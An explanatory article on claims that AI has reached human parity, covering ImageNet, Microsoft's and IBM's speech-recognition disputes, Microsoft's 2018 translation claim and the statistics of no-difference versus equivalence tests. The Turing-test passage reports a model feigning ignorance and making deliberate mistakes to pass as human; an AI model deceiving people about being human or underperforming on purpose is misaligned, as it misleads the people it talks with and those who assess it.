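# Claims that AI has reached human parity: their history, their methods and their consequences

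## What a claim of human parity asserts

A claim of human parity is a public statement that an artificial intelligence system does a particular task as well as people do. Companies and university researchers have made such claims since 2015, at first about recognising objects in photographs and transcribing telephone calls, and most recently about professional work. In October 2016, the chief speech scientist at Microsoft said of the company's transcription system, "We've reached human parity." Ten years later the company made a bolder claim about medicine. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's new diagnostic tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (International Business Times, 2026) gives the scores as 83% for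 the tool and 36% for doctors with access to reference works.

Newspapers repeat these claims, usually in shortened form, and investors and governments have used them to judge how soon machines will match people more generally.

### The five components

Every parity claim makes a comparison with five parts, though announcements seldom include them all: a system, a set of test items, a measure that turns answers into a score, a human baseline, and a rule for calling the two scores equal.

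The claim that "AI beats humans" at a task can be true of one system and false of another. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, collected scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tests (NLU is natural-language understanding). One of the ten, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. People scored 89.0% on it. The best specialised program, a little-known research system trained on that task, scored 92.4%, while ChatGPT, which millions of people were then using, scored 86.8% without such training.

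The test items usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. When the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer tells them apart, it has reached saturation, and researchers write a harder one. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, saturated quickly; by 2023 the human score stood 23rd in its public ranking. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that a human score on the old benchmark is then of little use, because nobody knows how the same people would have done on the harder replacement.

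The measure may be the share of correct answers, the proportion of wrong words in a transcript, or the preference of judges who compare two pieces of work without knowing who made them. The choice of measure determines which mistakes count and how heavily. Beaver (2022) observes in *Is AI at human parity yet?* that a transcript with only 1% of its words wrong can be useless if those words were the important ones, while one with 15% wrong may serve its user well.

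The human baseline is the score that people obtained on the same test. These people are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online pieceworkers. For six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, the benchmark's creators hired online workers at $23.75 an hour. The baseline for another task came from an earlier project that had paid about $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay explains part of the machines' lead on that task. People and systems also did not always answer the same set of questions. On BoolQ, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the number given to the systems.

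Researchers have since tried to make such details routine. The *BetterBench* (2024) checklist gives a benchmark full marks for its human score only if its creators explain how they obtained it, and the explanation should cover whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for more detail. Developers must report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any important difference between their test and the machine's.

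A claim of parity also needs a rule for calling two scores equal, which usually depends on statistical significance. A difference is statistically significant if a gap that large would rarely arise by chance when there is no true difference. By convention, "rarely" usually means less than one time in twenty. On BoolQ, people scored 89% on 100 questions. That score has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the same people might have scored anything between 83% and 95% on the full set. The best system's 92.4% falls inside that range, so the ranking put a machine ahead of people without enough evidence that it was better.

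Some announcements of parity compare raw scores without considering statistical significance, while others define parity as the lack of a significant difference. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Microsoft's researchers counted their system as equal to people if its quality scores did not differ significantly from those of human translations. But a small enough test will show no significant difference between almost any two performers. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) re-examined the same system and found ties of this kind, which came from rating too few documents.

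### A spelling test

An invented example shows how much each component matters. A system and 20 people take the same spelling test of 1,000 words, 800 easy and 200 hard, with one attempt at each word. The system spells 950 words correctly. The people average 940, their scores typically lie within about 25 words of that average, and the best of them gets 985. The system does better than the people on easy words (99% right, against 96%) but worse on hard ones (79%, against 86%).

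| What changes | System | People | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one attempt, average person, higher score wins | 950 | 940 | System better |
| System: a cheaper version, the one on sale | 925 | 940 | People better |
| Items: 500 easy words and 500 hard ones | 890 | 910 | People better |
| Measure: words right within two attempts | 952 | 965 | People better |
| Baseline: the best person | 950 | 985 | Person better |
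| Rule: a lead counts only if statistically significant | 950 | 940 | Parity |

Changing the items reverses the result, even though neither the people nor the system has learned or forgotten a word. Declerck and colleagues point out that an accuracy figure is a weighted average, with weights set by the mix of easy and hard items. The second attempt helps the people because they catch their own slips, whereas the system mostly repeats its misspelling.

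The significance rule makes the verdict depend partly on how many people are tested. With only 20 people, a ten-word lead is too small to reach significance, so the verdict is parity. A score of 930, ten words below the average, would also have counted as parity. If the researchers test 80 people instead, with the same average and spread, the ten-word lead becomes significant. The company can then announce that its system outspells humans, although the system spells no better than before and the best speller tested still beats it easily.

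### Parity and its near-synonyms

Superhuman performance is a stronger claim than parity. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) adopts and extends a definition from Microsoft's researchers, in which parity means no significant difference between machine and human, and superhuman performance means that the machine does significantly better. The machine is compared with whoever took part in the test. Chess and quiz shows set a higher standard because the machine had to beat the best players, as when IBM's Deep Blue played the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale on which a "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill and an "expert" one at least the 90th.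 At the top of that scale, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes it, "superhuman" means exceeding all humans. The spelling system with its 80 rivals would be superhuman by Toral's definition but would fall far short by this one.

"Human-level" has no settled meaning. Romero and colleagues say such claims depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people, which is a fair summary of the spelling test. In an announcement, "expert-level" generally describes the people who took the test, and only rarely where the system would rank among experts. "PhD-level" can refer to the difficulty of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with that label, specialists in the field average about 70% and leading models score 85–88%, according to Romero and colleagues. A doctorate also certifies that its holder can find a question worth asking and carry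 out the research, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

Being mistaken for a person is a different achievement again. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed what people now call the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to tell which is which, and the test is how well a machine could take the place of one of them. The machine may do best by performing worse at some tasks. Turing noted that its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would give it away, so it would make mistakes on purpose. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with five-minute conversations and several AI models. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human.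 Without those instructions the figure was 36%. Interrogators were among the most accurate when they chose the witness who lacked some knowledge that an AI would have, so a modern model has to feign ignorance to pass.

Even here the verdict depends on the criterion. Turing forecast that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Interrogators took the uninstructed GPT-4.5 for the human 36% of the time, so they were right 64% of the time, which meets Turing's forecast. Jones and Bergen used a stricter criterion, that interrogators should do no better than chance.

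Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can do most of the thinking tasks people can do. Morris and colleagues distinguish performance, which is how well a system does a task, from generality, which is how many tasks it does that well. A parity claim is about performance on one task. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and concludes that the AI of that year was narrower than such a person overall but far better at some specific tasks. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues set the threshold at the median person on most cognitive tasks (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They expect the first system that reaches it to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are. A long list of parity results can therefore accumulate well before anyone has AGI, and neither its length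 nor any single result shows how much remains. Companies have also written their own definitions of AGI into contracts, for purposes that have little to do with measurement.

### From 2015 to late 2026

The claims came in waves, each about a more demanding kind of task. In 2015 researchers announced that their image-recognition model was "the first to surpass human-level performance", a claim that drew wide media attention, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Claims about speech followed in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 came claims about news translation and about reading comprehension, where systems passed the human score on a popular set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The comparison then moved from tests that researchers had built for machines to tests that institutions had built for people. In 2023 OpenAI presented GPT-4 with a table of its results on school and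 professional examinations, including the bar examination. Since 2025 the comparison has been with working professionals and the work they produce, as in the announcement about doctors.

By late 2026 AI has passed the old human baselines on many of these tests, and some of its results have no human baseline. Genewein and colleagues list AI work from that year that includes candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for any computer, and a proposed computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Mathematicians and computer scientists had tried to settle both and failed.

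Machines have since caught up with people on many of the tasks in question, but that does not make the early parity claims right or wrong. A claim from 2016 or 2018 concerned one system, one set of items and one group of people, and its truth depends on what those were. It remains unsettled what each claim meant to its makers at the time and what everyone else took it to mean. The two could differ within a day. Microsoft's 2016 announcement compared its system's error rate with that of people transcribing the same conversation, and further down it listed background noise and unfamiliar accents as work still to do. The Next Web's *Microsoft's speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016) opened with the sentence "Robots are now just as good at transcribing speech as humans."

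## Which humans set the standard: image and speech recognition

The human score that an image-recognition model surpassed in 2015 came from one person, who had labelled 1,500 photographs. The photographs were from ImageNet, a collection used in a yearly competition between research teams. A program had five guesses to name an object in each picture, choosing from 1,000 categories.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they arrived at the 5.1% figure for human error. They built a web page that showed each picture beside the list of categories, with 13 example images for every category. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mainly because they did not know that the right category existed, so the researchers relied on two people who had practised. The first practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 and got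 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the program that had won that year's competition, did worse than the first person, with 6.8% wrong on the same 1,500 pictures, and better than the second, with 5.8% wrong on the same 258. Only the 5.1% came to be cited as human performance. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the web page as a doctoral student at Stanford, says that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet".

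The following February, He and colleagues (2015) reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that a Microsoft model had an error rate of 4.94% on all 100,000 test pictures. Its lead over the human labeller amounted to two or three pictures in a sample of 1,500, while chance alone could have moved the labeller's score by about a percentage point in either direction. The team warned that the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, because programs still failed on everyday objects that any person would recognise. More than a third of the labeller's errors came from confusing similar animals, such as dog breeds, and about a quarter came from overlooking a category, which more practice would have reduced.

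Five years later, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with five of its co-authors. The five trained on 3,000 pictures, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge about the hardest breeds. They also corrected the answer key, since nearly a fifth of the pictures have more than one right answer, and allowed one guess instead of five. All five beat the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points, scoring between 91.9% and 97.3%. The best model of 2020 scored 95.5%, ahead of two of them and behind three, so whether it had reached parity depended on which of these similarly trained people took the test. Three of the five had seen the test pictures at least six months earlier while correcting the key, which might have helped them, but the top scorer had not.

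Other researchers collected a new set of pictures using the original procedure. The people's scores changed by less than one point on the new set, while the models' scores fell by five to eight points. Part of the models' success was therefore specific to the original pictures.

Models have since become so accurate that the test's own labels are in doubt. By 2022 the best ones scored above 97% on a corrected version of the test. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a review of their remaining mistakes, found that nearly half were acceptable answers, though 40% were still obviously wrong to a person. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the pictures on which most researchers report their scores and concluded that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. They describe an earlier exercise in which trained annotators looked again at difficult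 pictures where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted the model's answer about half the time.

### Counting wrong words

Which people to measure became an open dispute in speech recognition, between Microsoft and IBM. Both companies used word error rate, the standard measure of a transcript. A scoring program lines the transcript up with a correct reference and counts the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

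word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of words substituted, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the reference transcript. Suppose a speaker says "I think we left the car keys on the table", which is ten words, and the transcript reads "I think he left car keys out on the table". The transcript substitutes "he" for "we", deletes the first "the" and inserts "out", so the word error rate is 3/10, or 30%.

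Insertions can push the word error rate above 100%. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) recorded a rate of more than 2,000% when OpenAI's recogniser Whisper got stuck repeating itself. The rate also depends on the rules for matching words, such as whether "gonna" matches "going to". The official rules for the test that Microsoft and IBM used make hesitations such as "uh" optional, so Microsoft deleted them from its system's transcripts before scoring.

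### Microsoft's transcribers and IBM's

That test included recordings from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates on these calls of 43% for a strong system in 1995, 19.3% for one in 2000 and 8.0% for IBM's own. It puts the human rate at around 4%.

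In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) traced the 4% human error rate to an earlier paper that credited a "personal communication" and gave no data that anyone could check. They then measured human error themselves.

Microsoft was already sending dozens of hours of recordings to a commercial transcription vendor every week. One transcriber typed out the speech from scratch, then a second listened again and corrected the text. One week, the researchers added the test recordings to the batch without telling the transcribers. Like the system, the transcribers received short segments, each a sentence or part of one, from one side of the call. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the researchers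 announced human parity.

The Switchboard part of the test is about two hours of talk by 40 speakers, or roughly 21,400 words, so the machine's 0.1-point lead amounts to about 21 words. The machine made some 1,240 errors and the transcribers 1,260. The machine's most common substitution was to write "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh" or "um". It did so 29 times, which is more than the number of words it won by. The two error rates did not differ significantly by the usual statistical tests, which is consistent with a claim of parity but not with the further remark by Xiong and colleagues that the system "edges past" the human benchmark.

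IBM's researchers thought the 5.9% human error rate looked high compared with the old figure of 4%, and in March 2017 they published their own measurement (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). They hired the transcription company Appen, which assigned people with a good record on past projects and familiarised them with the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Three transcribers worked independently, listening to the audio three or four times and spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of it. A fourth, more senior transcriber then checked all three transcripts.

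| Who or what transcribed | Switchboard error (%) | CallHome error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, ordinary service | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

IBM took the best of the three transcribers, transcriber 2, as the human standard, and by that standard nobody had reached parity. On Switchboard, IBM's system beat one transcriber and lost to the other two. On CallHome it lost to all three by at least 2.5 points, and Saon and colleagues called parity there "a distant dream".

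They also criticised the test because 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers appeared in the recordings that laboratories used to train their systems, some in as many as eight conversations, and IBM's models were very good at memorising how a particular person talks. If so, the machines' Switchboard scores overstated how well they recognised speech.

Microsoft replied in August with *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), which examined the four speakers who were missing from the training data. Microsoft's system got 7.5% of their words wrong, against 5.9% for the other 36 speakers, as expected if IBM's complaint was right. But the vendor's transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's recordings, showed a similar gap, 7.7% against 6.0%. The four were harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out some benefit from familiarity,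 but the comparison removes the evidence for a large one.

Stolcke and Droppo also compared the mistakes. People and the system mostly got the same short words wrong, such as "I", "it" and "and", and speakers who were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. The exception was that the system confused "uh" with "uh-huh". People seldom do this, because a speaker says "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to let the other person carry on, but the system used only the sounds and the likely sequence of words.

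At a speech-processing conference, they then showed attendees two faulty transcripts of the same utterance, one from the vendor and one from the machine, next to the correct text, and asked them to pick out the human one. The attendees were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most had some background in the field, so they were not easy to fool. But 353 trials were too few to distinguish guessing from a true success rate of 57%, and the attendees judged from the text alone because the audio playback had failed.

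### How much human effort to allow

Stolcke and Droppo did not dispute IBM's numbers. They counted 12 to 18 listening passes in IBM's procedure and agreed that it tested the limits of human accuracy much more thoroughly than their own. But they noted that people could do better still if there were more of them or if they could confer about disagreements, and asked where to draw the line.

Microsoft took ordinary professional practice as its human standard. This is a good choice for a company that wants thousands of calls transcribed, because it will hire a vendor on normal terms and needs to know whether a machine does as well as that vendor. Microsoft's procedure was also hard to bias in one respect, because the transcribers did not know about the experiment and worked as they usually did. IBM's transcription company knew about IBM's experiment and took an active part, and IBM picked its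 best transcriber by the scores on the test itself.

The accuracy of an ordinary transcription service depends on its price and deadlines as well as its transcribers' skill. The vendor's transcribers left out more words than the machine did, and Microsoft's researchers suspected that they were either reluctant to write down uncertain words or under pressure to work quickly. A hastier service would have set an even lower standard. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which prepares many of the recordings and transcripts used in speech research, had measured how much transcribers disagree on a similar set of calls. Very careful transcribers differed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. By the quick standard, IBM's 2015 system, with an error rate of 8.0%, had already reached parity a year before anyone announced it.

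Microsoft's 2016 system combined the output of many separate recognisers, none of which had an error rate below 6.4% on Switchboard by itself. The human result it was compared with came from one typist and one checker.

IBM's standard, the best careful human, suits a researcher who wants to know how much of a conversation anyone can recover from the recording, since mistakes people make in a hurry don't help answer that question. A demanding target also keeps a field from claiming parity too early. But the standard has no natural stopping point, a problem the ImageNet researchers had already met. When Russakovsky and colleagues counted a picture as correct if either of their two labellers had got it right, the human error on the 204 pictures that both had labelled fell to 2.4%.

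Beyond some point, extra effort stops improving what transcribers hear. Casual speech is often ambiguous, and Stolcke and Droppo point out that transcribers can agree more often by adopting common rules for doubtful cases, even if they understand the speaker no better. IBM's transcribers had studied the rules behind the reference transcripts, so some of their advantage may have come from following those rules rather than from better understanding.

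The choice of standard soon stopped mattering for Switchboard, because the two human figures were only 0.8 points apart and machines were improving fast. On CallHome they were 4.5 points apart, and differences in the transcribers' diligence probably don't explain the whole gap. IBM's transcribers could listen to the entire conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and habits of speech, while Microsoft's heard isolated segments. This matched Microsoft's system, which did not use earlier utterances at the time, but Stolcke and Droppo conceded that it deprived the transcribers of a possible advantage. The 2016 claim of parity on family calls was therefore much weaker than the one about Switchboard, because it held only for people who could not follow the conversation.

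### From 5.1% to the present

The same month, Microsoft reported a new system with an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) now described human performance as a range that depends on how much effort people make. Their system used the preceding conversation as context, which the vendor's transcribers had not had the year before. They tested it on Switchboard but not on CallHome.

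So by August 2017 a machine had matched a careful, selected professional at transcribing telephone calls between American strangers. People who used speech recognition at work noticed little of this. Beaver collected later measurements of commercial services, which showed error rates of 14–18% on podcasts by native speakers in 2020, and 32–59% on average for second-language speakers of English.

Today's systems are far stronger, and under some conditions they beat ordinary listeners. De Oliveira and colleagues played recordings of scripted sentences to 20 people, who could pause and replay them. With background noise added, the listeners got 85.6% of the words right, while two current recognisers, Parakeet and a version of Whisper, got 95.0% and 94.1%. In quiet recordings, the listeners got 95.1% and the recognisers 97.0% and 98.1%. The listeners were not professionals and, as far as the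 study describes them, were not selected for skill, so the comparison is closer to Microsoft's than to IBM's.

Automatic systems can still make more errors than careful transcribers, even on clear speech. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports an error rate of 5.14% for an automatic system on American religious radio. Two people who independently transcribed the same clips differed by 2.57%.

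Accents remain a serious weakness of speech recognition. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 prominent systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. The systems were reliable on mainstream American speech, often making almost no errors. In each set the researchers compared the standard accent with the accent that the systems handled worst, and the average gap ran from 9 points to 26. The gap shrank significantly with newer systems in only two of the eight sets. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports took accent diversity into account. The gap was larger still in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), where leading open models got about 38% of words wrong on Nepali-accented English, compared with 2–3% on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings.

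Meetings are difficult too, because several people talk, sometimes at once. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) lists error rates of 30–39% for seven commercial and open systems on clean meeting audio and 36–50% with noise. The most common error in every case was leaving words out. Playing recordings of Australian speakers at one and a half times normal speed also raised the error rate of OpenAI's transcription service from about 18% to 26% in *PAREDA* (2026), a set of recorded discussions about language research.

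These error rates are for machines alone. People also struggle with fast, overlapping or unfamiliar speech, and the figures do not show how much better people would do, or which people would do better. Tests of both on difficult audio have given mixed results. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared people and machines at extracting licence-plate numbers from damaged radio transmissions. People did significantly better than Google's recogniser under every condition, but a system based on Whisper beat them on one type of radio encoding when the interruptions were short.

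The choice of listener matters most when the speech is hard for nearly everyone. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a system adapted to one Czech speaker whose speech is very hard to follow because of illness. The researchers tested people on isolated phrases of one to three words and counted wrong letters instead of wrong words. Strangers had an error rate of 118%, so they understood essentially nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best, at 42%, was significantly more accurate than the system.

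## What counts as no difference: Microsoft's 2018 translation claim

In September 2016 Google switched its Chinese-to-English translation service to a neural network that reads whole sentences, where the old software had worked phrase by phrase. Raters fluent in both languages had scored translations by the new system, the old one and humans from 0 to 6, using 500 sentences for each pair of languages. From English to Spanish, the human translations averaged 5.50, the new system 5.43 and the old one 4.89. From Chinese to English the averages were 4.64, 4.26 and 3.69. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System: Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) called human and machine translations "nearly indistinguishable" in some cases, on sentences it described as isolated and relatively simplistic. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at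 Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016), which announced the switch, warned that machine translation was "by no means solved".

Slator, a news site for the translation industry, interviewed about a dozen researchers and company heads. Most welcomed the technology, but several objected to the wording. Joss Moorkens of Dublin City University would have preferred "Narrowing the Gap". Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh said that the claim raised "wrong expectations", and the consultant Kirti Vashee called it a marketing trick. Mike Schuster of Google replied that the full sentence in the paper was accurate, since it claimed only that the system approached average bilingual translators on some test sets. Google had no rule for when a gap counts as closed, so neither side could settle the argument.

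### Microsoft's rule and procedure

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, which Microsoft researchers released in March 2018, defines parity in two ways. Under the intuitive definition, a machine has reached parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent in quality to a human one. Under the statistical definition, it has reached parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between people's scores for its translations of a test set and their scores for human translations. Microsoft based its claim on the statistical definition.

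The test set was newstest2017, about 2,000 sentences from online newspapers that researchers had used in a yearly translation competition. Microsoft entered three research systems, Combo-4, Combo-5 and Combo-6, each of which chose among the outputs of six to nine neural networks. It ordered a new human translation from a vendor, whose translators were told not to use online translation tools. The raters also scored five other entries, including the competition's original human translation, which had known errors, and Google Translate output that people had corrected.

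Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. They did not see a reference translation, because a poor one would have distorted their scores. The researchers occasionally included a deliberately damaged translation and discarded the work of anyone who failed to give it a lower score.

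Some raters are generous and others strict, so the researchers standardised the scores. They subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores and divided the results by the typical spread of those scores. A score of 85 from a generous rater who averages 80 with a spread of 10 becomes +0.5, as does a score of 60 from a strict rater who averages 50 with a spread of 20.

The researchers then compared the systems two at a time with a rank test, which ranks all the scores of both systems together and checks whether one system's scores rank higher than chance would explain. Finally, they sorted the systems into clusters. Every system in a higher cluster scored significantly better than every system in a lower one, and systems in the same cluster counted as tied.

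| Cluster | Translation | Average score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft's Combo-6 | 69.0 | +0.237 |
| 1 | New human translation | 68.5 | +0.220 |
| 1 | Microsoft's Combo-5 | 68.9 | +0.216 |
| 1 | Microsoft's Combo-4 | 68.6 | +0.211 |
| 2 | Google's output, corrected by people | 67.3 | +0.141 |
| 3 | Sogou, the best system in the 2017 competition | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| 3 | Original human translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |
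| 4 | Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| 4 | Google's public translation service | 54.1 | −0.468 |

These figures combine three rounds of rating on one sample of sentences, with at least 1,827 ratings per system and nearly the same 15 raters each time. The researchers also ran one round on each of three other samples. In five of the six rounds, the new human translation had a higher standardised score than all three Microsoft systems, though never by a significant margin.

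The researchers said that parity did not mean the machine outperformed people or made no mistakes, and that the result would not necessarily hold for other languages or kinds of text. When they checked 500 of Combo-6's sentences, they found wrong words in 7.6% and missing words in 5.5%. In Microsoft's announcement, Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, called the test "the best-case situation" for data and resources. The announcement also noted that the company's products did not yet include the new techniques. The company's translation blog was less careful. Its post *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018) opens by describing a system that translates from Chinese to English as accurately as a human, and does not mention news text until the next sentence.

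### Why a tie is weak evidence

A significance test may find no difference because the two translations are equally good or because the test was too small to tell them apart. The statistical definition counts both cases as parity, so weaker tests find parity more often. The company that hopes to announce parity usually designs the test.

In Microsoft's own data, for example, the corrected Google output landed in the same cluster as the new human translation in each of the three rounds on the first sample. When the researchers combined the three rounds, the corrected output fell to a lower cluster, although the translations were the same and only the number of ratings had grown.

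That number was less impressive than it looked. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* points out that the 1,827 ratings per system included quality checks, and that the rest covered only 181 different sentences, each rated nine times. Repeated ratings measure fairly precisely what the raters thought of those 181 sentences, but they are much less informative about how the systems compare on news in general. According to the same paper, if the human version of a sentence outscores the machine's 56% of the time, the rank test detects this in only 47% of evaluations with 165 sentences, and in 82% of those with 385.

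The choice of test probably mattered too. Microsoft's researchers wrote their definition with a paired test in mind, which compares the two translations of each sentence directly. The rank test ignores the pairs, so differences in difficulty between sentences usually make a small gap harder to detect.

### A worked example

Suppose judges who compare a human and a machine translation of the same sentence truly prefer the human version 60% of the time. A researcher collects 50 comparisons, leaving out ties, and applies a two-sided sign test at the 5% level. This test calculates how often 50 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the judges did.

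Fifty tosses split 33 to 17 or more unevenly 3.3% of the time, and 32 to 18 or more unevenly 6.5% of the time. The human version therefore needs at least 33 wins to be significantly better. With a true preference of 60% it wins 30 on average, and the chance that it reaches 33 is

P(33 or more wins) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(50−k), for k from 33 to 50, ≈ 0.237

C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 50 comparisons the human version wins. In the other 76% of cases, the researcher finds no significant difference and can claim parity by Microsoft's definition, even though the judges favour the human translation by three to two.

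### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting any data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The researcher then calculates a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Researchers usually use a 90% interval because it limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. Drug regulators use this method for generic medicines, since a small trial that found no difference from the original drug would prove little.

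In the translation example, a researcher might decide that the two versions are equivalent if judges prefer the human one between 40% and 60% of the time. If the human version wins 30 of the 50 comparisons, the 90% interval for the true preference runs from about 47% to 72%. It includes 50%, so the sign test shows no significant difference, but it also extends well past 60%, so the equivalence test does not show that the versions are equivalent. The result is inconclusive because 50 comparisons are too few. Even a 25–25 split gives an interval from 38% to 62%, which is wider than the margin, so no result from 50 comparisons could establish equivalence.

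| Comparisons | Judges prefer human 60–40: sign test finds no difference | Judges prefer human 60–40: equivalence test passes | Judges have no preference: equivalence test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 54% | 3% | 24% |
| 200 | 21% | 5% | 77% |
| 400 | 2% | 5% | 98% |

A company whose system is slightly worse than people is most likely to meet the no-difference rule with a small test, while a company whose system really is as good is most likely to meet the equivalence rule with a large one.

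The no-difference rule can also fail by denying parity over a small gap. As in the spelling test, a larger sample can make such a gap statistically significant, so a system could lose its claim to parity because the evaluation used more raters.

Equivalence tests also have a weakness, because somebody has to choose the margin. It is hard to know what two points on a 100-point slider mean to a newspaper reader, and a generous margin would allow almost any two systems to count as equivalent. But critics can see the margin and argue about it. The no-difference rule also has a margin, but the size of the test sets it without anyone choosing it. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) estimated how large this margin usually is in machine translation (MT) evaluations. They examined 4,004 comparisons between pairs of systems from Microsoft's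 internal evaluations, with about 600 ratings per system. Such evaluations could reliably detect differences of two to three points, but most differences between systems were smaller.

The published scores allow a rough equivalence test of the 2018 claim. Combo-6 led the new human translation by 0.017 on the standardised scale. A reasonable margin is 0.079, the gap between the new human translation and the corrected Google output, because the study treated that gap as a real difference. If all 1,827 ratings are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the lead runs from about −0.04 to +0.07, which is inside the margin. If the sample size is instead 181, the number of sentences, the interval runs from about −0.16 to +0.19, which extends well beyond the margin in both directions. The correct interval is somewhere between the two, because an average of nine ratings varies less than a single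 rating. So the claim might pass, but only if we assume the repeated ratings added a lot of information.

### The case for Microsoft

Microsoft's researchers printed their definition of "human parity", said that they had chosen it, and explained that meeting it made the machine statistically indistinguishable from people, not better than them. Readers of the paper could tell what the term meant, whereas Google's "bridging the gap" had been unclear. Vashee, who had been harsh about Google, granted in a later article that Microsoft's claim was narrower and "more restrained" (Vashee, in *The Unending Quest for Human Parity MT*).

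The Microsoft researchers also mostly followed accepted practice. The slider, the standardised scores, the rank test and the clusters all came from the yearly competition, and the total number of ratings per system was similar, so if the test was too weak, most others in the field were too. Wei and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the 2018 study, cite it as an evaluation that met the community's standard and declared a tie after finding no significant difference on a reasonable budget.

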